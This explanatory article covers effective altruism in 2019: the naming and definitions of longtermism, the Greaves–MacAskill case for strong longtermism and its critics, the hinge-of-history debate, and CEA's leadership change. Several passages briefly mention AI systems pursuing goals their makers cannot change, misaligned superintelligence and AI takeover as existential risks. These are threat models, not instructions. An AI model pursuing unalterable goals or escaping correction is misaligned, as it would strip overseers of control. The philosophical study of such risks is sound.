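# Effective altruism in 2019: longtermism, the hinge-of-history debate and funding for AI risk

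## How longtermism was named and defined

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good, and acts on them. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, uses a shorter definition, "the project of trying to find the best ways of helping others". The movement took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford and among donors and charity analysts in the United States. Its members group the world's problems into broad cause areas to which a person can direct money or a career. In 2019 the main ones were global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

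Most early members gave to global health, where trials could measure what a donation achieved. Some later moved to existential risk through the same reasoning. A donor who compares charities by the good each dollar does, and who counts people not yet born, may well conclude that a catastrophe ending human history would do far more harm than any disease. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2003. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* described how an AI system more capable than its makers might pursue goals they could no longer change. Few people were working on that problem, so an extra researcher or dollar seemed likely to achieve more there than in a crowded field.

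Three Oxford philosophers did much to turn this reasoning into an explicit doctrine. In 2009 William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. By 2019 MacAskill was the movement's best-known spokesman, and Ord was finishing a book on existential risk, *The Precipice*. Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics and decision theory, directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

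### A name for the view

For years, people who held this cluster of views had no name for it. In *'Longtermism'*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 July, MacAskill (2019) recalled that the usual phrase was "people interested in x-risk reduction". Ord's book made the need for a better term urgent, and Ord and another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, began leading discussions about one. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism", which then spread with little further promotion. He defined it as the view that the most important determinant of the value of our actions is their effect on the very long-run future.

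Some of his complaints about the old phrase were about style. He thought it was clumsy jargon, and that its double negative was less inspiring than "ensuring the long-run future goes well". People also tended to take "existential risk" to mean only extinction, although the term covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential.

MacAskill's other complaints were more fundamental, because they separated a moral view from a list of projects. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century, and cheap to prevent, can work on existential risk purely for the sake of people alive today. Someone who cares intensely about the far future can work instead on changing people's values, designing political institutions before they become fixed, or speeding up economic growth, which the economist Tyler Cowen favours. He wanted a word compatible with any empirical belief about how best to improve the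 long run, much as "environmentalism" does not commit anyone to a particular energy policy.

By 2019 he thought the word was in danger of covering a mishmash, and he proposed three grades:

- Longtermism is an ethical view particularly concerned with ensuring that long-run outcomes go well.
- Strong longtermism goes further: nothing should concern us more than how the long run turns out.
- Very strong longtermism is the view that long-run outcomes are of overwhelming importance.

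MacAskill's 2017 definition had been a definition of strong longtermism. He now used "longtermism" for the mildest view, mainly because of how he expected people to receive it. He guessed that most people would find the mild view attractive, whereas even proponents of strong longtermism found it unintuitive. He thought that if the public came to treat the long run as one important priority, that would achieve most of what he wanted. Successful movements had made similarly modest claims. Feminists, for example, hold that upholding women's rights is important, but need not hold that it always matters most. The philosophies he could think of that put one thing above all others were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, and he did not want to copy them. None of these reasons was an objection to strong longtermism itself, and he and Greaves were writing a paper defending it at the time.

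He gave the unqualified term "longtermism" a minimal definition with three parts: people who live in the future matter just as much, morally, as people alive today; society currently privileges present people over future people; and we should correct this and help ensure that the long-run future goes well.

Ord had suggested describing longtermism loosely, as a philosophy especially concerned with improving the long-term future, instead of defining it, so that the idea could evolve as liberalism has. MacAskill replied that loose "-isms" cause confusion, citing the opposite meanings of "liberal" in Britain and America, and he feared that an undefined "longtermism" would come to mean the strong view. Greaves suggested a different minimal definition, that the intrinsic value of an outcome is the same whenever it occurs. Under her definition, a longtermist could still think that trying to influence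 the far future is hopeless, which would leave that question open for research. MacAskill found this too broad because he wanted the word to lead people to act.

The second of his three parts is a claim about present society, so longtermism would stop being true if society came to care about the future as much as it should. He accepted this odd consequence.

### The strong thesis and the case for it

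Strong longtermism needed a more careful definition. MacAskill's informal version was that the primary determinant of the value of our actions today is how they affect the very long-term future. He pointed out himself that this doesn't capture the intended idea. Suppose two actions are each worth 1,000,000 units in the long run, while in the short run one adds 10 units and the other adds 5. Long-run effects supply over 99.99% of the value of each action, so the case fits the informal definition. But because those effects are equal, anyone choosing between the actions should consider only their short-run effects.

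What matters, then, is the difference between options. Greaves and MacAskill (2019), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper of that September, built their definitions around it:

- Axiological strong longtermism is a claim about value. In a wide class of decisions, the option that is best ex ante (judged by what one can expect at the time of choosing) lies within a fairly small subset of the options, namely those with the best ex ante effects on the very long-run future.
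- Deontic strong longtermism is a claim about duty. In a wide class of decisions, the option one ought, ex ante, to choose lies within that same small subset.

The "very long-run future" begins at a surprisingly distant date, say 100 or even 1,000 years from now. Someone choosing between actions can therefore rank them first by their effects after that date, and use earlier effects as little more than tie-breakers. In the example above, the two actions tie on distant effects, so the "small subset" contains both of them and the thesis fails, as it should.

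The paper's central example is Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who wants to improve the world as much as she can and does not mind how. The argument rests on two premises. The first is that the expected number of future people is very large. If civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people in each century, that number is a quadrillion (10^15). The second is that all consequences matter equally, whenever they occur.

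Greaves and MacAskill then compare two actions by the average yearly difference in their expected value over the short run (ΔS) and the long run (ΔL). If the short run lasts t years and the whole future lasts T years, the total difference is t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL. A 1% chance of a billion-year future amounts to ten million expected years, or 100,000 centuries. If the short run is one century, the long run therefore matters more as long as ΔL is more than about a hundred-thousandth of ΔS.

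Our actions would not meet even that low bar if their effects faded quickly. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and regard it as the most serious objection to their view. Their answer relies on attractor states, which are conditions the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. A world government might be another, as might rule by advanced AI systems, whose goals could be copied from machine to machine indefinitely. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares the world to a golf ball that wind pushes back and forth across a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Changing the odds of which hole the ball falls into makes a lasting difference.

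The figures for AI run as follows. Suppose $1 billion of well-chosen grants would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and that smaller sums have proportional effects. Shivani's $10,000 then buys a reduction of one in ten billion. Multiplied by a quadrillion future people, that is worth 100,000 lives. Given to the Against Malaria Foundation, at about $3,500 a life, the same money would save three. The malaria figure rests on a charity evaluator's cost-effectiveness model, while the 0.001% is an assumption made for illustration, and the comparison is only as good as that assumption. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a sceptic has to reject every such pathway, and also Shivani's two fallback options: paying for research into what would work, or saving the money for a better moment. (That September MacAskill took up the matter of timing directly, in an essay on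 whether the present is the most influential time in history.)

### Must future people count equally?

The first objection to MacAskill's post was to the clause he had thought least controversial. A commenter known as Larks wrote that many people, including some he had met at EA events, gave future generations no weight. Because caring about them at all was already unusual, he argued, someone who cared about the indefinite future but applied a modest discount should surely count as a longtermist.

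David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, agreed, citing his work on asteroid and comet impacts. He argued that valuing only the present generation of one country would justify developing alternative foods, and that valuing everyone now alive would also justify asteroid detection and deflection. Valuing hundreds of future generations would add food stores and comet defences, at a cost of many trillions of dollars, and looking further ahead would justify still more. He thought the risk from impacts was very small compared with nuclear winter or advanced AI, and concluded that equal weight was infeasible as a guide to action.

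MacAskill replied on 31 July that he was making a narrower claim. If the members of any population lived at different times, but each person's well-being stayed the same, the outcome would be exactly as good. On this view, a parent may still put her own child ahead of two strangers, and a person may still spend $10 on the cinema when bed nets would do more good. Denkenberger later accepted that this largely addressed his concern.

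The principle does exclude discounting well-being merely because it comes later, and MacAskill would not compromise on this. He noted that economists typically assume a discount rate of about 1.5% a year. At that rate, the value of a benefit shrinks by a factor of about 4.4 over a century, 1,700 over 500 years and 2.9 million over 1,000 years. An economist using this rate still gives some weight to people a billion years from now, but saving 2.9 million people in 3019 would count for no more than saving one person in 2019. MacAskill wanted a definition that excluded this position, and he could find no non-arbitrary position between it and counting well-being equally whenever it occurs.

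Larks had a lower discount rate in mind, but any constant rate above zero eventually makes benefits in the distant future negligible, and the case for strong longtermism depends on those benefits. A rate of 0.01% a year divides benefits 1,000 years away by only 1.1, but it divides those 100,000 years away by about 22,000.

Equality may be less widely accepted than MacAskill supposed. He cited a survey he had run with Aron Vallinder, which he read as showing broad public agreement that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today. David Moss, another commenter, objected that respondents dislike saying that some people matter less than others and tend to agree with statements they have never considered. His own survey had given quite different results. Greaves and MacAskill describe a zero rate as fairly uncontroversial, but only 38% of respondents in the expert survey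 they cite endorsed a rate at or very near zero.

### Can anyone predict effects so far away?

Even if future people's interests count equally, the effects of present actions may still wash out over time. Forecasters do poorly even a few years ahead, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney asked how much of the expected value claimed by longtermists remains after accounting for that. Tarsney presented a formal model of the problem in a June 2019 talk at the Global Priorities Institute, and later developed it in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a paper for the journal *Synthese*.

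He compares spending $1 million on public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk, which slightly raises the probability that civilisation survives the next thousand years. The second gain lasts only until a later event makes it irrelevant, either a further catastrophe that would have destroyed civilisation anyway or the rise of another intelligent species that would have replaced us. If such events occur at a yearly rate r, then r acts like a discount rate on the far future, even for someone who values future lives as much as present ones.

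If humanity stays on Earth at its present size, the longtermist grant is worth roughly p × v ÷ r. Here p is the change in the probability of survival, v is the value civilisation produces each year, measured in public health grants, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. Tarsney puts v at 600,000 and makes a deliberately low estimate of p. He assumes that if all humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could surely raise its chance of survival by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10^-14. On these numbers, the longtermist grant is worth more than the public health grant only if r is below 0.000000012, or one event in some 80 million years. In a second model, civilisation spreads to other stars and the value at stake grows with the cube of time. The threshold then rises to 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400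 years. Tarsney finds it plausible but far from obvious that r is that low.

Much of the gap between Tarsney's thresholds and Greaves and MacAskill's confidence comes from p. Their illustrative figure for AI implies a p of 10^-8 for each $1 million, half a million times Tarsney's. With their figure in his Earth-bound model, the grant has the higher expected value whenever r is below 0.006 a year, or one event in about 170 years. Only the most pessimistic published estimates of present-day risk are higher. The dispute therefore depends as much on what a grant achieves this century as on the far future, and nobody had good evidence about either.

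Tarsney argues that a person unsure about r, or about whether humanity will settle the stars, should average over the possibilities, and that the average strongly favours the longtermist grant. On some reasonable views of the world, however, nearly all of that average comes from minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Philosophers call the willingness to stake money on such chances fanaticism, and a person who rejects it can decline the conclusion. By contrast, Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that because so many models and scenarios are still open, we should take the high-stakes ones into account. That is persuasive for scenarios with a probability of 1% or so, but less persuasive for the far smaller probabilities that worry Tarsney.

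### Do high stakes create a duty?

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen granted that long-run effects dominate the value of our options, but he objected to inferring a duty from this. Greaves and MacAskill had defended the inference with a stakes-sensitivity argument. They reasoned that the best options for the long run are enormously better than the rest, and that personal prerogatives and moral constraints tend to be outweighed when so much is at stake, so one ought to choose what is best for the long run. They compared the case to Britain in the Second World War, when people were obliged to make sacrifices that nobody could have demanded in peacetime.

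Mogensen (2019), in *Staking Our Future*, argues against the middle premise with a well-known example. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. With enough viewers, the sum of their small pleasures may outweigh his agony, yet most people think we should rescue Jones however many are watching. If they are right, the amount of value at stake can grow without limit and still not settle what we ought to do.

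Mogensen thought a different problem was more damaging. Almost anything we do to improve the distant future also changes who will be born, so the people who enjoy the better future are not better off than they would otherwise have been, because they would not have existed. Southan, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, illustrates the point with a woman called Hiroko, who will be equally content whatever she chooses. It seems permissible for her to have a mildly happy child rather than none, and equally permissible to have no child rather than a gloriously happy one. It is then hard to see why she may not have the mildly happy child rather than the gloriously happy one, even though the second would be better. If she may choose this way once, she may do so repeatedly, and the accumulated loss can grow without limit. Mogensen admits that permissibility does not always carry across a chain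 of comparisons, so he claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. In his view, the far future gives us strong reasons that justify working for it but do not require us to.

Greaves and MacAskill had anticipated an argument of this kind. They thought it would also rule out a duty to fight climate change, since climate policy changes who will be born too, yet governments plainly have that duty. The reply has some force, though a critic can base part of that duty on harm to people already alive. Later versions of their paper use a more cautious principle, limited to cases with no serious moral constraints and comparatively minor personal costs. This does not resolve the case of Hiroko, who violates no constraint and loses nothing either way.

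In *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, Chappell replies to the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who rejects even the cautious principle on the ground that our duty to help others is limited. He appeals to what a good person would do instead of to duty. He imagines a person whose finger rests on a button that would save a drowning stranger without any sacrifice, but who declines to press it because saving strangers is not her cause. A good person would press it, whether or not declining breaks a duty. This seems right for donors like Shivani, who already want to do the most good they can, and it means Mogensen's objection hardly applies to them. Tarsney's objection does apply to them, because it bears on which grant does more good.

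### The wording since 2021

In November 2021 MacAskill added a note to his old post saying that, after many discussions, he had settled on a simpler definition for his next book, *What We Owe the Future*. Under it, longtermists regard improving the long-term future as "a key moral priority of our time", and strong longtermists regard it as *the* key moral priority. He dropped the clauses about equal moral weight and society's bias towards the present.

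The wording was still in use in 2025, when the publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume with chapters by supporters and critics, called the long-term future "one of the key moral priorities of our time". In academic papers, however, the drift that MacAskill feared in 2019 has partly happened. Tarsney uses the plain word for a claim about what we ought to do all things considered, and *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, uses "longtermism" to mean the strong kind. The paper separates a minimal version from an expansive one. The standard arguments show at most the minimal version, in which a few choices, such as where to send the next philanthropic dollar, depend on a few risks to the far future. Many longtermists believe, and many critics fear, the expansive version, in which nearly all our choices should depend on the far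 future, even after society has spent heavily on it. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm view on which is more plausible.

Floris (2026) addresses the question Larks raised in the first comment on the post, arguing that a person who denies distant future people equal moral status must give up strong longtermism but can consistently hold the moderate view in MacAskill's 2021 wording.

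## Whether the present is the most influential time in history

Greaves and MacAskill had left Shivani, their imaginary philanthropist, the option of saving her money for a better moment. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which he posted on the EA Forum on 3 September 2019, MacAskill asked whether a better moment is likely to come. He had noticed that people who accepted strong longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most in choosing between actions, usually also took seriously a separate claim, that we are living at the most influential time ever. He called this the Hinge of History hypothesis and took a "time" to be a century. He guessed that many longtermists he knew gave the hypothesis a probability above 30%, but he thought the right figure was far lower.

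The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made the ethics of future populations a serious subject. In that book he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if humanity acted wisely, it would survive this dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. He hardly argued for the claim, as MacAskill noted in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the book chapter that grew out of the post.

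MacAskill defined one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living then, provided she spends it on direct work instead of investing it. This measures how much one person can do with a fixed amount of resources, so an eventful century can rank low if many people are alive. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but a single person might have been able to change more in the seventeenth, when there were a fifth as many people. Influence also depends on knowledge. Hunter-gatherers could have sped up technological progress more than anyone can now, but they had no way of knowing that this might help the distant future.

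MacAskill argued that longtermists don't have to believe that the present is the most influential time in history. They might think they do because, if most generations could do nothing about the far future, only an exceptional one would have reason to try. But with stakes this large, he argued, even a 0.1% chance that the present is the most influential time could make work on extinction risk worth more than anything with short-term benefits. A time can also offer good opportunities without offering the best in history. Even someone certain that the present offers none could invest, so that later longtermists have more to spend when opportunities arise.

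### Value Lock-in and the Time of Perils

Two common views would make the hypothesis, or something close to it, true. MacAskill associates one of these, the Value Lock-in view, with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. They thought it likely that people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) this century, and that it would soon become a superintelligence. Its goals, or those of anyone who managed to control it, would then determine the rest of civilisation's history. MacAskill credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the decisive moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the values of the next, whether through AI, genetics or advanced brainwashing.

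The Time of Perils is the astronomer Carl Sagan's term for a stage at which a civilisation can destroy itself but may lack the wisdom not to. On this view, humanity entered that stage with nuclear weapons, will soon face engineered pathogens as well, and will eventually leave it, after which the yearly risk of extinction will fall to a very low level. The view depends on this later fall, because if the risk stayed high for ever, humanity could expect only a short future, and the reason for caring so much about extinction would disappear. It also requires people today to be unusually well placed to reduce the risk, perhaps because so few others are trying. The two views overlap a good deal in practice. In *The Precipice*, Ord put total existential risk this century at about one in six, and almost two-thirds of that came from misaligned superintelligence.

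### The argument from coincidence

MacAskill set out these views without examining them in detail, because he doubted that any argument of their kind could be strong enough to show that ours is the most influential century. Civilisation might last for billions of years, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the most influential century in all that time were this one.

MacAskill roughly estimated the prior probability that ours is the most influential century, meaning the probability before looking at the evidence. The last stars to form naturally will do so in about a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, we can expect at least a million centuries to come. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance for ours is one in a million. MacAskill acknowledged that early centuries have more people after them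 to influence, so he also tried spreading the probability over only the first tenth of civilisation's history, which gives a prior of 1 in 100,000.

Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a number called the Bayes factor. Raising a claim's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 10,000. Statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive, and a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a factor of around 3. The arguments for Value Lock-in and the Time of Perils were informal, mostly concerned events that had not happened, and had received little criticism from outsiders. MacAskill could not see why they should count for about 3,000 times as much as a well-run trial.

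He reached a similar answer with another argument. If this were the hinge of history, people would surely see signs of it, but people could have seen such signs at other times too, such as during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation or the two world wars. If, conservatively, only one of the past hundred centuries would have looked like the hinge to those living in it, the signs are 100 times more likely at the real hinge than at other times. That Bayes factor of 100 raises a probability of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000.

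A low prior is not enough to discredit a belief. Any particular order of a shuffled 52-card deck has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who sees the cards dealt in that order is right to believe it. If the cards come out in perfect order, from two to ace in each suit, the observer should doubt that anyone shuffled them. That order is as likely as any other from a shuffled deck, but far more likely from an unshuffled one. MacAskill called such cases "fishy", and he thought the belief that one lives at the hinge of history was fishy too, because bad reasoning could also explain it. Present events are more vivid than distant ones, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously, himself included, have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

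MacAskill raised his estimate to between 0.1% and 1% because of general features of the present, such as its early place in history and its fast economic growth, though he said that the range felt made-up and unstable. Starting from a prior of 1 in 100,000, this increase requires a Bayes factor of between 100 and 1,000, so he was giving broad, informal considerations far more weight than a clinical trial would carry.

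### Growing knowledge and simulations

MacAskill's next argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that influence has risen with knowledge, and knowledge is still growing. He supposed that most longtermists would rather someone in 1600 had passed her resources on to us than spent them trying to shape the far future. She would have known nothing of AI, expected value or how long humanity might last, and might well have done harm. Much the same holds for someone in 1900, and even in 1990. Philosophers took up population ethics only in the 1980s and uncertainty between moral theories only around 2000, so he thought we should expect discoveries of similar importance and leave more of the decisions to better-informed people in the future.

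This argument is less persuasive to anyone who wants the future to reflect their present values, whatever later generations come to believe. A Victorian, for example, might have preferred to spend money promoting Victorian values, even clumsily, rather than leave it to us.

MacAskill gave less weight to an argument about simulations. Our descendants might run many simulations of the most important period in their past, so someone who seems to live in that period should suspect that she is in one. If she is, her future will probably be short, and preventing extinction would achieve less. He treated this as a special case of the "fishiness" argument, and preferred more ordinary explanations for why the present seems so influential, such as that some of the arguments for that view are weaker than they look.

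### Ord's reply

Ord answered in the comments that MacAskill's conclusion depended mostly on his prior. He agreed that the evidence could not overcome a prior that low, but thought it wrong to give every century the same probability. He argued that probability should diminish with distance when a range extends indefinitely in one direction, and especially in this case, because an early extinction or lock-in rules out a later one.

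Ord illustrated this with Laplace's law of succession. Suppose an event has a fixed chance of happening in each period, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, apparently without a decisive event of this kind, so the probability for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord slightly preferred a variant that gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 4,000.

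Ord then measured time in human lives. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is equivalent to about a twentieth of history so far. The probability of a decisive event becomes 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 on the variant, and ordinary evidence could easily raise it above 10%. Someone who gave Ord's 1 in 20 only a 10% chance of being the right prior would still start at about 0.5%, which is 500 times MacAskill's figure.

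MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people instead of centuries, and that earlier people are more likely to be influential. But he thought he and Ord were discussing different propositions. Ord's figures were for "there is a lock-in or extinction event this century", while his own were for "I am at the most influential time ever". The first could be true even if nobody alive could do anything about it, in which case saving might still be the better plan.

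To show that Laplace's rule does not fit his own proposition, he imagined a world in which only three people will ever live. The rule gives the first person a 1/2 probability of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. These sum to 3/4, but they should sum to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential. The missing 1/4 is the probability that the event does not happen in three periods, which makes sense for extinction but not for this case. Under the same rule, the first human should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. The answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the industrial revolution.

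Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength or beauty when the total population is known. He used it here because an extinction or lock-in would give its century a decent chance of being the most influential. His main claim was only that the prior should fall over time, and he conceded that this implied neither his high figure nor MacAskill's low one. But he found the uniform prior suspicious too, because it left almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, even after one had considered the evidence.

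Another commenter on MacAskill's post distinguished predicting when something first happens from predicting when it peaks. For example, the first year in which anyone was named Steve probably came early, while the year with the most Steves could come much later. Ord's prior suits the first kind of prediction, and MacAskill's suits the second. Extinction is hard to classify because it is a first that could also make its century the most influential.

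In March 2020 MacAskill added a correction, saying he had meant that *if* civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1/n. His original wording had divided 1 by the *expected* number of centuries, which can give a very different answer. Suppose humanity has an even chance of ending this century and an even chance of lasting a million more. The expected number of centuries is then about 500,000, but leaving the past aside, the chance that this century is the most influential is about a half, because there is an even chance that no other century follows. The corrected argument applies to the joint claim that ours is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead, so it no longer implies that early extinction is almost impossible.

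### The debate after 2019

In November 2020 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, returned to the argument. He calculated that a 0.01% chance of humanity lasting a trillion years, at a constant level of risk, implies a risk of extinction of about one in a billion per century. He thought it more sensible to start from the risks we can observe and infer that a very long future is unlikely. He acknowledged that this objection did not apply to MacAskill's revised version, but he had another that did. If humanity has a vast future, he argued, being among the first hundred billion or so people is already extremely improbable. If a tenth of those people are alive today, living in the most influential century is only about ten times more surprising than living so early. He concluded that the coincidence should make us doubt that we are really early, and suspect that the future will be short or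 that we live in a simulation, but that it gives us little reason to doubt that early people have great influence.

He added that the same suspicion of claims to an exceptional position counts against saving. If money can compound for centuries, the people who live early enough to invest it have far more power over the future than almost anyone after them. MacAskill was not contradicting himself, because his definition of influence excludes investment, but the suspicion still applies.

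MacAskill's 2022 chapter in a volume on Parfit's legacy reframed the claim to be about people instead of centuries. It became the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He relied on the self-sampling assumption, under which you should initially treat yourself as chosen at random from everyone who ever lives. With a trillion trillion people to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row.

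In a footnote he set Ord's proposal aside as "a red herring", because he thought reasons for expecting early people to be influential belonged with the evidence. He took two such reasons seriously. The first is that civilisation is still small and confined to one planet, so any given sum is an unusually large share of total resources. The second is that growth is too fast to last, since at 2% a year for 10,000 years the world economy would reach 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. He concluded that history's most influential people could easily belong to the next few millennia, but he saw no strong reason to single out those alive today. The final probability is the same whether these reasons are counted as part of the prior or as evidence, so long as they are given the same weight.

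Andreas Mogensen replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that this differed from Parfit's claim. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when survival is especially uncertain. MacAskill's definition assumed a vast future, so anyone who knew that the claim was true could stop worrying about extinction. Mogensen suggested requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the prior rises by at least thirteen orders of magnitude, to about 1 in 77,000. It remains low mostly because many other people alive today could be the most influential, which is irrelevant to whether one should act now or later.

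Mogensen also questioned the argument from growing knowledge, because it depends on an unclear distinction between direct work and investment. MacAskill counted time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seemed to count spreading lasting values, for example through a religion, as direct work. The natural definition of investment, using resources now for a distant benefit, would cover everything a longtermist does. Even with a clear definition, a donor needs to compare what the two options achieve at the same date. If direct work and investment have both become more valuable since 1600, the trend in direct work is no reason to save. This gap is serious because MacAskill had chosen his definition to guide the choice between the two.

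### Spending now or saving

The case for waiting starts with compound interest. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If returns exceed world growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy also grows sevenfold. A delay of two centuries would use up almost none of a billion-year future. Longtermists who think the present is unexceptional therefore have reason to save, build the movement, or fund research in social science and moral philosophy. If they think it is exceptional, they have reason to spend now on reducing the risks from AI and engineered pathogens, as Open Philanthropy was doing with its AI grants.

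MacAskill thought that significant spending on direct work might be justified whether the probability that the present is the most influential time was 30% or 0.1%. He complained mainly that almost nobody was considering the alternative. Some people soon did, and the EA Forum's topic page *Hinge of history* lists an October 2020 report on investing to give by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations.

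Greg Lewis, another commenter, pointed out that donors need only compare the present with times they can pass resources to, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill accepted this in his chapter, though he still thought it unlikely that people today could do the most good of anyone in that period. The concession greatly weakens his original numerical argument, because a uniform prior over ten centuries gives ours a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential.

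Shlegeris favoured a course between the two. He expected work on AI safety to be more useful shortly before AGI arrived, so he wanted to spend the years until then building a field that could do it. This also meant waiting, but for a particular event a few decades away, whereas money in a general fund might go unspent for thousands of years without anyone knowing what it was for.

### MacAskill's later views

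MacAskill has since moved a long way towards the people he was criticising. By 2022 the economist Robin Hanson, reviewing *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, took him to be claiming that the next century or so is the most important time in human history. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill attributed his change of mind largely to a change of method. His scepticism had rested on the "outside view", which expects broad trends to continue. He had since compared it with the "inside view", which reasons from the processes underneath those trends, and thought the inside view had produced better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He admitted that the comparison was informal and that the best forecasters did not share many of his current views. He also argued that investment in AI was growing from a tiny share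 of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five to ten years should bring an unusual amount of progress.

That August MacAskill defended a version of Value Lock-in in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper for Forethought, the research group where he now works. He argued that a dominant power could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and reload the original to check that later systems had not drifted from it. Rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and so on indefinitely. MacAskill expected the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If a million centuries mattered equally, each would account for about a millionth of the variance. His estimate is much closer to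 Parfit's view than to his own 2019 post, but it measures how much this century will settle, not how much a donor can do about it.

In 2026 he has written mainly about managing the transition to advanced AI. In an 80,000 Hours interview published that April, he said that the character that companies give their AI systems now could influence the character of a superintelligence.

Recent progress has strengthened the first premise of Value Lock-in, that AGI will arrive this century. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation group METR, found that public models are quickly getting better at the abilities that matter for AI research. The gains are clearest on tasks whose results a computer can check. Judgement lags behind, and METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed,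 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took separate METR evidence from inside Anthropic as a strong reason to expect the full automation of AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion to follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

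## The Centre for Effective Altruism, its pledge and its survey of leaders

MacAskill counted recruiting altruists as a form of investment, and in 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was the organisation most responsible for that work. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours had founded it in 2012 as a joint legal entity, and it had since added its own programmes.

CEA ran the EA Forum, where MacAskill published his posts on longtermism and the hinge of history. It held conferences for about 500 people in San Francisco and 560 in London, and funded smaller ones that volunteers organised in Boston, Stockholm and Sydney. It advised local and student groups and made 30 grants totalling $874,962 to people building them. Two of its staff handled what it called community health, which ranged from mediating conflicts to helping members in a mental health crisis. CEA also housed two fundraising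 projects, Giving What We Can and EA Funds. EA Funds lets donors give to a cause area and leave the choice of grants to specialists. Its four main funds paid out $9.8m that year, more than CEA's own spending.

### New leadership and a narrower focus

Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who had become chief executive in early 2018, left CEA in January 2019. In *Announcing a change of leadership at CEA* (2019), posted on 8 February, CEA wrote that she had agreed to step down and that everyone involved thought this was in the organisation's best interest, but gave no further reason. Max Dalton, an economics graduate who led the content team, became interim executive director.

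A search committee of five, including MacAskill, asked more than 70 people for recommendations and looked closely at about a dozen candidates. CEA's trustees then gave Dalton the job permanently, which the committee announced on 18 October in *Max Dalton appointed as CEA's Executive Director* (2019). Joan Gass, who had co-founded a non-profit and studied at Stanford's business school, joined soon afterwards as managing director. Open Philanthropy, which supplied about two-thirds of CEA's funding, was also involved in choosing Dalton. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, advised the committee extensively, and he and Claire Zabel, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker on CEA's UK board, contributed to the final recommendation.

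The committee conceded in its announcement that CEA's work on its projects "has not consistently been at the standard we would like". Some readers took this as a sign of deeper trouble, and in November the committee softened the wording and said it was pleased with the year's progress.

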